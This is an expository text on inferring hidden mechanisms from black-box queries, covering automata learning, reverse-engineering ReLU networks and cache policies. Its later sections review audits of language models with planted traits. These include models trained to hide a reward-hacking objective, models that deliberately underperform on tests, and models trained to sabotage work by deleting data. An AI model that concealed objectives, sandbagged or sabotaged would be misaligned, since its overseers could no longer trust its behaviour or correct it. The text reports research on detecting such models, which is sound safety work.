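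According to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), L* runs in time polynomial in the number of states of the smallest equivalent machine and the length of the longest counterexample. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the work by a roughly fixed factor, whereas in an exponential search it would square the work.

### Doing without the teacher

Real black boxes do not come with a teacher, whose counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of queries an investigator needs. Consider a lock with two buttons that opens for a single code of n presses, which a machine with n + 2 states can recognise. Angluin proved that an investigator may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find the code if the teacher only answers yes or no to proposals. For a code of 20 presses, that is 1,048,575 queries for a machine with 22 states. If the teacher gives counterexamples, the investigator can find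 the code with one query by proposing a lock that never opens, because the only possible counterexample is the code.

One substitute for the teacher is to test the proposed machine on random inputs. If the machine is wrong on at least 1% of them, the chance that 500 independent tests all miss the error is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Angluin showed that an investigator who replaces each equivalence query with enough random tests will probably get an approximately correct machine. "Approximately correct" here means that the machine is rarely wrong on inputs drawn the same way as the tests. A model in which the lock never opens can meet this standard, because random inputs almost never open the lock.

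The other substitute is a systematic set of tests, which can guarantee a correct answer if the investigator knows an upper limit on the number of states. The number of tests grows quickly. If the true machine could have d more states than the proposed one, and there are k possible inputs, she may have to try all kᵈ sequences of d inputs from each state. With ten inputs and six extra states, that is a million sequences per state. The upper limit is a structural hypothesis, because she cannot establish it by experimenting on the box.

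### Bank cards and network protocols

Many real devices have parts that behave like small finite-state machines. Researchers at Radboud University learned models of the payment software on bank cards from several countries. Learning took between 855 and 1,696 queries per card and produced models with four to eight states. The Dutch banks' own applications all had the same model, while each of the other cards had a different one. The models revealed some peculiarities but no security problems.

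Another Radboud project studied a card reader for internet banking, using a Lego robot to press the keys. The learned machine had four states and revealed a security flaw. The machine learned from a newer version of the reader had three states and did not have the flaw.

Radboud researchers also studied nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, and found new security flaws in three of them. The learned machine for Java's implementation had two routes to the exchange of data where there should have been one. On the extra route, both sides would treat the connection as secure although anyone on the line could read the client's data. The researchers learned a new machine after a security update, and it no longer had the extra route.

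These projects recovered, at best, the smallest state machine that behaves like the software. If that model is correct, it is enough to find a flaw, because any unwanted path in it also exists in the software, but it is not enough to repair the flaw, because it doesn't show how the code is organised or which line contains the mistake.

The researchers also had to make the software fit the hypothesis. A network message contains addresses, numbers and keys, so there are far too many possible messages to treat each one as a separate input. People who knew the protocols wrote translators that reduced the messages to a few types. In a study of TCP, which controls how computers exchange data over a network, researchers had to exclude repeated messages and behaviour that depended on timing, so the result described a simplified version of the software.

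### Finding artificial neurons from kinks

For some neural networks, queries can reveal individual parts and the connections between them. Many networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Suppose a box contains two such units and computes

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
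|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The graph is flat up to 1, has slope 2 from 1 to 3, and has slope 1 after that. An investigator who assumes that the box sums the weighted outputs of ReLU units can explain each kink by a unit that switches on or off there. The slope changes by 2 at the first kink and by −1 at the second, and these changes equal the weights in the formula.

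The kinks do not fully determine the units. One ambiguity is *scaling*, since 2·ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(2x − 2) and ½·ReLU(4x − 4) give the same output for every x and no query can distinguish them. Another is *sign*, since 2·ReLU(1 − x) has the same kink but is active on the other side of it. In this example, the flat part of the graph on the left determines the sign. If the first unit were active there, it would contribute a slope of −2, and the second would contribute a slope of 1. Neither slope is zero, nor is their sum, so both units must be off on the left.

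Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this reasoning to networks with several layers. (Körding is the Kording of the microprocessor study.) If a network has two inputs, x and y, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. A unit in the second layer has a bent boundary. Suppose one computes

ReLU(w·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1),

where w is the weight of its connection to the first-layer unit ReLU(x). Consider the part of its boundary where y is positive. To the left of x = 0, the first-layer unit is off and the boundary is the horizontal line y = 1. To the right, the unit is on and the boundary is y = 1 − wx. The boundary bends where it crosses the first-layer unit's boundary, and its new slope is −w. An investigator who traced the two lines could therefore read off the weight between two units that she had never observed directly.

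Rolnick and Körding proved three theorems about fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit receives the outputs of the whole previous layer.

1. A unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If two boundaries cross and neither bends, the units are in the same layer.
2. The boundaries determine the number of layers and units, and all the weights and constants in the hidden layers, up to scaling and the order of the units within each layer.
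3. An algorithm can find the boundaries, and so recover the network, from queries alone. It does not need to know the network's size in advance.

The theorems assume that the network computes a different linear function on each side of every boundary. This can fail if a whole layer switches off for some inputs. The second and third theorems also assume that the boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere. If a unit is on only when one of its inputs is off, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output, so queries can't determine the weight's exact value.

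All three theorems also exclude a "measure zero" set of exceptional networks, meaning that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of producing one. A designer could easily build one on purpose, for example by making two units switch on at exactly the same point, so that they look like one unit.

Rolnick and Körding tested their algorithm on small networks whose weights they knew. They trained some to recognise handwritten digits or to memorise labels for 1,000 random points, and left others untrained. The algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers with very small errors. The number of queries needed for this layer grew in proportion to its number of units. The algorithm also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks with very small errors, but sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights.

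The theorems cover networks of any depth, so the experiments confirmed them only in part. The method also needs precise numerical outputs, and Rolnick and Körding point out that adding noise to these outputs would defeat it. Hamidi (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm*, describes a 2020 method by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that needs fewer queries but has to start from a known architecture. Hamidi proposes fitting a weighted sum of many small linear pieces to the network's outputs. This sum could predict the outputs well, but finding out which unit is responsible for which piece would take more work.

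Even a perfect list of weights would not settle which algorithm a network uses, as the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza shows.

### The rules of a processor's cache

A processor keeps copies of data in *caches*, small memories much faster than main memory. A cache consists of many sets, and each set has a few lines that hold one block of data each. If a program needs a block that is already in the cache (a *hit*), access is quick. If the block is missing, the processor fetches it, and a rule called the *replacement policy* determines which block it overwrites. Manufacturers often publish little about these policies.

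In *CacheQuery*, Vila, Guarnieri and colleagues (2019) learned the replacement policies of several caches in three Intel processors by measuring access times. They assumed that a policy is a deterministic finite-state machine. Its inputs are "the program used line i" and "free a line", and its output is the number of the line to free. They also assumed that the policy ignores what the data are. Otherwise, they would have had to learn how a cache stores blocks as well as how it replaces them.

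The researchers could not give the policy these inputs directly and could only load blocks and time each access. Suppose a set with two lines contains blocks A and B, and they load a third block, C. To find out which block C replaced, they load A again. If the load is slow, C replaced A. But loading A may change the cache, so before testing B they have to return the set to its starting state and repeat the sequence. A program called Polca automated this, and a standard program for learning finite-state machines used the results as answers to its membership queries.

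They first tested the method on simulated caches with seven well-known policies. It learned each policy for at least some cache sizes. The largest machine had 32,768 states and took 34 hours to learn.

On the real processors, the method found a known policy, tree-based pseudo-LRU, in all three first-level caches and one of the second-level caches. Vila and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the learned machine with one they had written by hand. The other two second-level caches shared an undocumented policy with 160 states. After using an Intel feature to reduce the number of lines per set to four, the researchers found another undocumented policy, with 175 states, in the third-level caches of the same two processors. They learned the policies of only certain sets in these caches, and the other sets can switch between those policies.

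A list of 175 states and their transitions is hard to understand, so Vila and colleagues added a second structural hypothesis. They assumed that the policy gives each line an age and changes the ages by simple rules, as many published designs do. A program then searched for rules that reproduced the learned machine exactly. It found the following rules for the 175-state policy:

- Every line starts with age 3, and a new block gets age 1.
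- If a program uses a block again, its age becomes 0 if it was 1, and 1 otherwise.
- A new block replaces the first line from the left whose age is 3.
- If no line has age 3, all the ages go up by 1 until one does.

If a program loads four new blocks, the ages of the four lines go from 3333 to 1333, 1133, 1113 and 1111, and then back up to 3333. If the program then uses the second block again, the ages become 3133, and the next three new blocks will replace the other three. The policy therefore protects data that a program has used more than once, which would be hard to see in a table of 175 states.

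The search failed for pseudo-LRU, even though that policy has only eight states for four lines. Pseudo-LRU keeps one tree for the whole set, but the template allowed only an age for each line, and the failed search was some evidence of this mismatch. The rules for the new policies reproduce the learned behaviour exactly, but they may not match the circuit. Vila and colleagues note that a different random starting point might lead the program to different rules. The rules are a plausible guess because they closely resemble a published policy called SRRIP.

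In the microprocessor study, Jonas and Kording had the state of every transistor in a much simpler chip. Vila and colleagues saw only whether each access was a hit or a miss, but still recovered a rule the processor follows. They chose their inputs, and needed more than 50,000 queries to learn one 128-state policy. They knew that the chip had a cache, how many lines each set had, and which addresses belonged to which set. Control of the operating system also let them switch off other cores and the *prefetchers*, which load data before a program asks for it.

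However, Vila and colleagues also asked a much narrower question than Jonas and Kording, who wanted methods that would help explain a whole processor.

### False hypotheses

Sometimes a false assumption can be detected during learning. Vila and colleagues failed to learn how the third-level cache of their oldest processor worked, partly because they could not reduce its size and partly because one of its sets gave different results for the same sequence of accesses. The learning program assumed a deterministic machine, which cannot behave this way, so it reported an error. Using the wrong procedure to reset the cache caused the same kind of error, which helped the researchers find the right procedure.

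Other false assumptions would be harder to notice. If the replacement policy responded to hints from the prefetchers, which the researchers had switched off, the learned machine would be correct only with the prefetchers off. The researchers acknowledge that their method may return an incorrect policy if its assumptions are false. Even if the assumptions hold, they guarantee only that either the learned policy is correct or the true policy has more than k additional states, where k is a small number they choose. In the tests on simulated caches, k was 1. With the same value for the 160-state policy, the true policy could still be a different one with 162 states.

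The ReLU example shows how a wrong answer can look very good. Suppose a box computes x² by some smooth process that involves no ReLU units, and the investigator tries the whole numbers from 0 to 4. She assumes that the box contains ReLU units and finds that

ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3)

gives 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, exactly as the box does. Between these points it is never off by more than 0.25. If she uses steps of 0.01 instead, she will find 400 units, and the largest error between 0 and 4 will be 0.000025. Yet all 400 units are fictitious. At x = 10, where the box outputs 100, the model with 4 units predicts 58 and the one with 400 units predicts about 64.

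She could discover the mistake by taking smaller steps and watching the number of units. For a real ReLU network, this number stops growing once the steps are small enough, but for x² it keeps growing because the slope changes everywhere. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm looks for kinks by comparing slopes at neighbouring points and searching more finely wherever they differ. On x² it would presumably continue until rounding errors hid the differences. But an investigator with a fixed number of queries might well stop at 400 units and take the tiny error as proof that those units exist.

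A false hypothesis can also be close enough to the truth to be useful. Suppose each ReLU in a network had a slightly rounded corner. An investigator who assumed sharp corners would still find roughly the right units in the right places, but she would be wrong about how they behave near the corners.

### Data without choice

L* works because the investigator can request the reports she needs. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan et al., 2021) instead studies an imaginary scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has to explain the data she is given. She has an error-free record of how a system behaved in various situations, and she knows what class of mechanisms the system belongs to. She has to find a description of a mechanism in this class that fits the record and is short enough to publish.

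Rich and colleagues proved that this can be impossible in practice. If descriptions can be any length, then for some scientific languages no algorithm can solve the problem. If their length is limited, Dr Conjectura can in principle try every description, but for some languages no method is *tractable*, meaning that none runs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With 100 observations, for example, a search might take 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. These results hold whether she wants to know what the system computes or which algorithm it uses.

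Rich and colleagues argue that the problem remains intractable even if Dr Conjectura's explanation has to fit only half of the data. Narrowing the search to one kind of architecture, based on a theory of how minds are organised, does not help either, unless the architecture can compute very little. They add that if she happens to think of a correct explanation, she can check it against the record quickly.

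These worst-case results show that no efficient procedure works for every record, but a particular record may still be easy. Rich and colleagues conclude that cognitive scientists should tolerate many different approaches rather than look for a single procedure that generates good explanations. That advice is reasonable, although the theorems don't show that any particular scientist's problem is hard.

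The results are consistent with Angluin's, even though finite-state machines are among the simplest mechanisms, because the data come from different sources. Finding the smallest finite-state machine that fits a given set of observations is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The difficulty comes from missing reports, as the faulty pulse counter shows. Suppose a record contains the counter's reports after 0, 1, 2 and 5 pulses, which are "even", "odd", "even" and "even". An investigator who cannot send more pulses has to consider four possibilities for the reports after three and four pulses, and these lead to different machines. With 100 missing reports there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. An investigator using L* would send three pulses and read the report.

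### Hypothesis or choice of inputs?

Without a hypothesis about the system's structure, choosing inputs doesn't lead to a unique answer. Infinitely many curves pass through the points the investigator has measured, however many values of x she tries, and only the assumption about ReLU units lets her single out f(x). For a finite-state machine, she needs at least a limit on the number of states.

Even with a suitable hypothesis, whether she finds the answer can depend on the choice of inputs. If every recorded x is greater than 3, the outputs of f(x) all lie on the line x + 1, so millions of observations would not reveal the two units. A few well-chosen queries would reveal both. Rolnick and Körding cite earlier work showing that recovering a ReLU network from randomly drawn inputs is hard in general. They mention exceptions for networks with one or two layers and inputs drawn in particular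 ways.

To learn finite-state machines, L* needs both chosen inputs and counterexamples. Choosing inputs is not enough by itself, as the lock shows. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* reports that no algorithm can learn these machines in polynomial time using only equivalence queries, which return counterexamples.

How much the choice of inputs matters also depends on how specific the hypothesis is. Andreas Abel and Jan Reineke studied the same cache problem as Vila and colleagues, but used random sequences of accesses and compared the processor's hits and misses with those of about 300 simulated policies. Vila and colleagues describe this approach as highly efficient and accurate in practice, and their own method confirmed several of its findings. The approach can't identify a policy outside the list, but random inputs were good enough with so few candidates. Similarly, Lueckmann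 and colleagues used an accurate wiring diagram to recover much of the simulated fish's circuit from recordings made with only a few kinds of visual motion.

For some systems, choosing inputs carefully hardly helps. Each failed attempt on a combination lock rules out only one code, so no order of attempts is better than trying the codes in sequence. An investigator would do much better with a hypothesis about the code, such as that it is the owner's birthday.

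The hypotheses about caches, bank cards and ReLU networks came from people who had designed similar systems and described them in manuals, standards and papers. Neuroscientists have no designers to consult, so they have to get their structural hypotheses from anatomy, recordings and earlier theories. A wrong hypothesis could fit their data as closely as the 400 fictitious units fit x².

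## Behavioural tests on systems with a planted answer

The researchers who learned Intel's cache policies knew what kind of rule they were looking for, but people who test language models often don't know what there is to find, or whether there is anything. To measure how well investigators do in that position, researchers deliberately put a rule, trait or objective into a system and ask a person or a program to find it. This *planted answer* lets the researchers mark the result right or wrong.

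A planted answer usually leaves most of the mechanism unknown. If researchers train a model to flatter its users, they know its *disposition*, meaning what it tends to do and when, but nobody can say how the model's weights produce the flattery. An investigator can therefore get a perfect score on most of these tests without recovering any of the mechanism.

### Small functions in a box

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested language models as investigators on more than 2,000 small functions. The functions take numbers, strings of letters or words. One gives the capital of any country outside Asia. Each investigator was an *agent*, a language model that can run commands. It could call a function on any input and see the output, but it could not read the function's code.

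For numbers, the agent had to write a program g that imitates the function f. The program passed if

average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)² < 0.1.

For strings, the program's outputs had to match exactly. The agent also described the string and word functions in English. A second language model then read each description and picked which of three examples fitted it, so guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4 was the best of the four models.

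| Function | What the agent produced | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Program | 33% |
| Strings | Program | 23% |
| Strings | Description | 82% |
| How closely a word relates to a concept | Description | 56% |
| Facts, such as a country's capital | Description | 78% |

Overall, GPT-4 failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. The two scores for strings differ so much because a vague description can be enough to pick one example out of three.

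In one run, GPT-4 collected the right data and misread them. The function was

f(x) = 5.2 − 4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)),

which stays at 9.7 for low values of x, drops steeply around 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 tried every whole number from −50 to 50 and saw outputs of 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. Yet it placed the drop between −6 and 0. At x = 0 its program gives 0.7, while the function gives 9.7. The program is badly wrong on only about 12 of the 256 units in the test range, so its error on the formula above works out at about 0.04, and it would pass.

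With words, the usual problem was that GPT-4 chose uninformative inputs. It tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues supplied ten words, two of them relevant, its score on concepts rose from 56% to 89%, whether or not it could also test its own words. On facts, it scored 74% with the supplied examples alone and 92% when it could also make its own queries. The agents also tended to miss small exceptions, such as a group of countries for which the function returns nothing.

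A correct formula could still misdescribe the system's mechanism. For 15% of the numerical functions, the system was a small ReLU network that approximated the formula. An agent that answered "the absolute value of x" would pass, although the network was adding up the outputs of many artificial neurons.

### Passive data and chosen queries

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so those scores are mainly of historical interest. A later study, also on a model that newer ones have since overtaken, looked at why an investigator benefits from choosing its inputs. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave GPT-4o three kinds of black box. One was a short program that turns a list of whole numbers into a single number. Another generated strings by a rule, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The third compared two baskets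 of goods using a formula from economics,

U = (a₁x₁ʳ + … + aₙxₙʳ)^(1/r),

where each x is the quantity of a good, each a is its weight, and r controls how well one good can substitute for another. The box reported only which basket had the higher U, and GPT-4o had to estimate the weights and r.

With passive data, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples, and its scores stopped improving after about ten. A program for *Bayesian inference* kept improving. It starts with a probability for every rule in a given class, then raises or lowers each probability according to how well the rule predicts each new observation.

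Unlike Bayesian inference, GPT-4o did not account for how unlikely the observed strings would be under a looser rule. Suppose an investigator sees ten strings, each with as many As as Bs. All of them fit the looser rule "some As, then some Bs". But if each run of letters were equally likely to be any length from one to five, the looser rule would produce ten matching strings in a row only about once in 10 million attempts (5¹⁰ is 9,765,625). An investigator who can choose queries can test the looser rule more easily by asking whether the box could generate AAB.

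GPT-4o scored higher on all three kinds of box when it could add up to 50 rounds of its own queries to ten initial examples, though it still did not match Bayesian inference. Chosen queries help L* by supplying missing information, but this was only part of the benefit for GPT-4o. When Geng and colleagues gave it the queries and answers from an earlier run as a finished record, it did worse than when it chose the queries itself. Llama 3.3 gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's record but did better with its own queries. Having to state a hypothesis and test it seems to have helped the models detect their mistakes.

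People who examined 20 very poor answers for each kind of box found two common errors. For the list programs, 17 of the 20 answers were too complicated, with patterns the data did not require. For the economic formula, 16 of the 20 overlooked information in the data. Answers for the string rules showed both errors in similar numbers.

All the boxes in this study were free of noise. A language model marked the descriptions of the programs and string rules, and a full mark required a correct description of what the box computes, but not of its algorithm.

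### Decision rules inside a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in language models. They trained 720 copies of a small model to answer yes or no to a case described by ten facts. Each copy followed its own *decision tree*, a series of up to four questions about those facts. A rule might be to answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

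A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each answer, a third to give a confident false reason based on other facts, and a third to give no reason. An agent then saw ten random cases with the model's answers, and had to state the rule and predict the model's answers to 90 more. Some agents also saw the model's stated reasons, and others saw the output of one tool for reading its internals.

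When the stated reasons were true, the agent that read them did at least as well as any agent with an internal tool. When the reasons were false or missing, the best tools, which estimate how much each fact affects the answer, improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other tools gave no reliable benefit, apparently because they detected which facts the question mentioned, whether or not those facts affected the answer. The transistors tuned to brightness were misleading in a similar way.

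The agents saw only ten cases and could not choose more. A tree with four questions on every path has 16 endpoints, so ten cases leave at least six unseen. The results therefore apply to small amounts of passive data, and an agent that could choose its cases might have done much better.

Zhong and colleagues trained each model until it followed its decision tree more than 95% of the time, so they know which facts determine the answer and at what thresholds. They do not claim that the models contain decision trees; the weights might implement the tree by a quite different process. An agent that recovered the tree exactly would know how the model is disposed to answer these questions and could predict its answers to more of them.

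### Blind audits for a hidden objective

The agents in *Pando* knew that the answer was a rule about ten facts, but investigators in a blind audit know only that a model may have something wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a model the objective of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

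That is an impressive result for an open-ended search, but it comes from one model and four teams, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. The game also allowed evidence beyond behaviour, so the result doesn't measure what investigators can find with black-box access alone. In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A model that hides an ability behaves like one that lacks it until somebody finds a prompt that brings the ability out.

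Replacing the human teams with agents lets researchers repeat an audit many times. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and the other half from invented documents that describe it. Because the models often revealed their behaviour when asked, the researchers then trained them not to, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

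The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a limited investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This standard is generous, and the difficulty was in thinking of the right hypothesis. An agent that already knew the list of behaviours could name the same ten every time and succeed on 40 of the 56 models (71%) without sending a prompt.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
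|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one other way of drawing text from the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |

The table lists only black-box tools, the best of which did better than the tools that read or altered the models' internals. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. One tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

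However, this comparison is between particular tools used by a particular agent. With ordinary chat, the agent recognised a model's bias against regulating AI in only 1 of 16 runs. With a tool that lists active internal features, it did so in 8 of 16, because it saw features related to regulation and asked about the subject. Some other tools, including two black-box ones, did even better on the same model. In all these cases, the internal evidence gave the agent hints about what the model might do. The agent did not have to explain how the features produced the bias, and would have earned no marks for doing so.

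Agents often failed to benefit from useful evidence they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the black-box tools, the agent never used it. Other agents followed false leads. Agents with access to summaries of ready-made test conversations sent the model about a third as many prompts of their own. They were better at finding models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with ordinary chat) but worse at finding models with a strong concern for animals (37 against 60).

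Some agents misread what they saw. One behaviour was to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as excessive agreement with the user. Because they got the circumstances wrong, these agents would wrongly predict what happens in a long conversation where the user never expresses an opinion.

### Saboteurs and false alarms

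Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the test does not measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of an Anthropic model trained to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, and two versions without this training as controls. The sabotaging models were not trained to hide what they were doing. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results.

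The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two innocent models. The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the individual conversations that contained sabotage, but summarising the results obscured this evidence. If ten conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 1, the average is 1.04. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

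The innocent models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if the innocent models had behaved as well as the released ones, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

False alarms can be much more common than in that audit. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which a language model read answers from other models and either described each one's hidden quirk or concluded that it had none. For an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk, the auditor correctly concluded that there was none only 49% of the time under one prompt and 53% under another. It rarely did so under a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal. When the auditor wrongly reported a quirk, it usually described a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

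The planted answer can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. These were smaller models than the ones behind AuditBench's main results, and different prompts might have brought out more of the behaviour. Still, an auditor who reports that a model lacks its documented trait may sometimes be more accurate than the planted answer.

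### From a disposition to a mechanism

Some tests do look inside the model for a counterpart of the planted trait. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to promote a fictional dessert, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Its method compares a model's internal activity with patterns shared by a set of reference models, then analyses what is left over. A feature related to the planted objective ranked first in all six runs.

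The analysts already had conversations that showed the objective and could compare them with conversations that did not, so they knew the disposition before they looked for the feature. Finding the feature is a step towards mapping the behaviour onto parts of the model, but it does not explain the mechanism that determines when the model mentions the dessert. The reference models also lacked the objectives by design. A trait shared by most language models would presumably not stand out in the same way.

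### Asking the model about itself

Another kind of behavioural evidence is the model's own description of how it decides. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, compared such descriptions with numbers they had trained into GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They invented 100 shoppers and other decision-makers, each choosing between pairs of options that differed in five attributes. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher total

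w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where each x is the option's rating on one attribute. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor space a weight of −40, and the flats are otherwise equal, a flat rated 0.9 for height and 0.8 for space scores 40 on these two attributes. One rated 0.5 and 0.1 scores 36, so he takes the first. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make new choices and estimated the weights that best explained these. The standard method assumes that the probability of choosing option A over option B is

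1 / (1 + exp(−[w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + w₅(a₅ − b₅)])),

where a and b are the two options' ratings. The estimated weights correlated strongly with the planted ones, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
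|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model with planted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The reports could not have come from common sense, because the weights were random, or from reading the models' choices, because the choices and the reports were in separate conversations. However, the correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

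Plunkett and colleagues call the weights internal processes, but they measured them from the models' choices, and a lookup table like Block's could make the same choices. The models' reports are therefore evidence that a model can describe its disposition in some detail, but not evidence of how it arrives at a choice. A model can also describe a method it does not use, as Claude does when it explains how it adds two numbers. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training the models to choose in a certain way may also have trained them to describe themselves as choosing that way.

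### Are planted traits easier to find?

These tests would be a poor guide to real audits if planted traits were much easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction.

Tools that read a model's internals probably have an unfair advantage on many planted traits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small part of a model's internal activity, in ways that people can often interpret. A trait learned gradually from a large body of text might be spread more widely. Planted traits can also be easy to find through conversation, since most of the AuditBench models would have disclosed theirs more readily without the extra training.

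That extra training could also make a planted trait harder to find than an ordinary one, because a model that picks up a bad habit by accident has not necessarily learned to deny it. How researchers plant a trait also greatly affects how often the tools succeed. With the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

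Planting a trait can damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the decision-tree models from *Pando* and found that their general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. One of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, which left an auditor with less evidence. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, which restored much of the lost quality. One internal tool then improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models, the same tool also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The tool may therefore work better on ordinary models than these tests suggest.

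More realistic planted traits could narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues also trained models to make biased medical decisions of a kind that a medical model might learn from its training data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Here too, the auditor's success depended partly on how much the training had damaged the rest of the model.

Few studies directly compare planted and unplanted dispositions. Plunkett and colleagues did so when they asked their models about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted. Planting made little difference for this narrow kind of disposition. The correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for the smaller model, slightly lower than for the planted weights, even though common sense could have helped with the new characters. After practice, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.70, again close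 to those for planted weights.

Auditors care about broader traits, but nobody has a complete list of those that ordinary training produced. Anthropic reports that its agent also noticed unplanted traits that the company had described when it released Claude 4, including a tendency for some conversations to drift into spiritual bliss. These finds do not give a success rate comparable to 7 out of 10, because an unplanted trait that everyone missed would not be counted.

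## Whether the limits apply to behavioural tests of language models

Most of the audits with planted answers asked investigators only what a model tends to do. It would be natural to hope that more conversations, or cleverer ones, could also reveal how the model does it. The microprocessor study suggests an argument against that hope:

1. Methods that began without a structural hypothesis failed to explain the microprocessor, although the investigators could see every part of it.
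2. People who test a language model purely through its behaviour see much less, and they often begin without a structural hypothesis too.
3. Language models do not differ from the microprocessor in any way that makes up for this.
4. So purely behavioural tests do not recover the mechanisms of language models.

A method that fails with plenty of evidence should also fail with less, but only if the investigators with plenty of evidence could do everything that those with less can.

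### What went wrong on the chip

Jonas and Kording could choose only which of three games the chip ran, although they write of their "ability to perform arbitrary experiments" on it. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, had divided a neuroscience experiment into three steps: selecting the signals of interest, probing the system with carefully chosen stimuli, and getting the data out. The simulated chip made it easy to select signals and extract data, but offered hardly any choice of stimuli.

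The methods may therefore have failed because nobody could control the inputs, rather than because nobody had a hypothesis. Poor inputs explain some of the errors quite well, since the apparent "Donkey Kong transistors" and the transistors tuned to brightness both depended on what the games happened to do. A person with access to a language model can write any prompt, so these errors are weak evidence about tests of language models.

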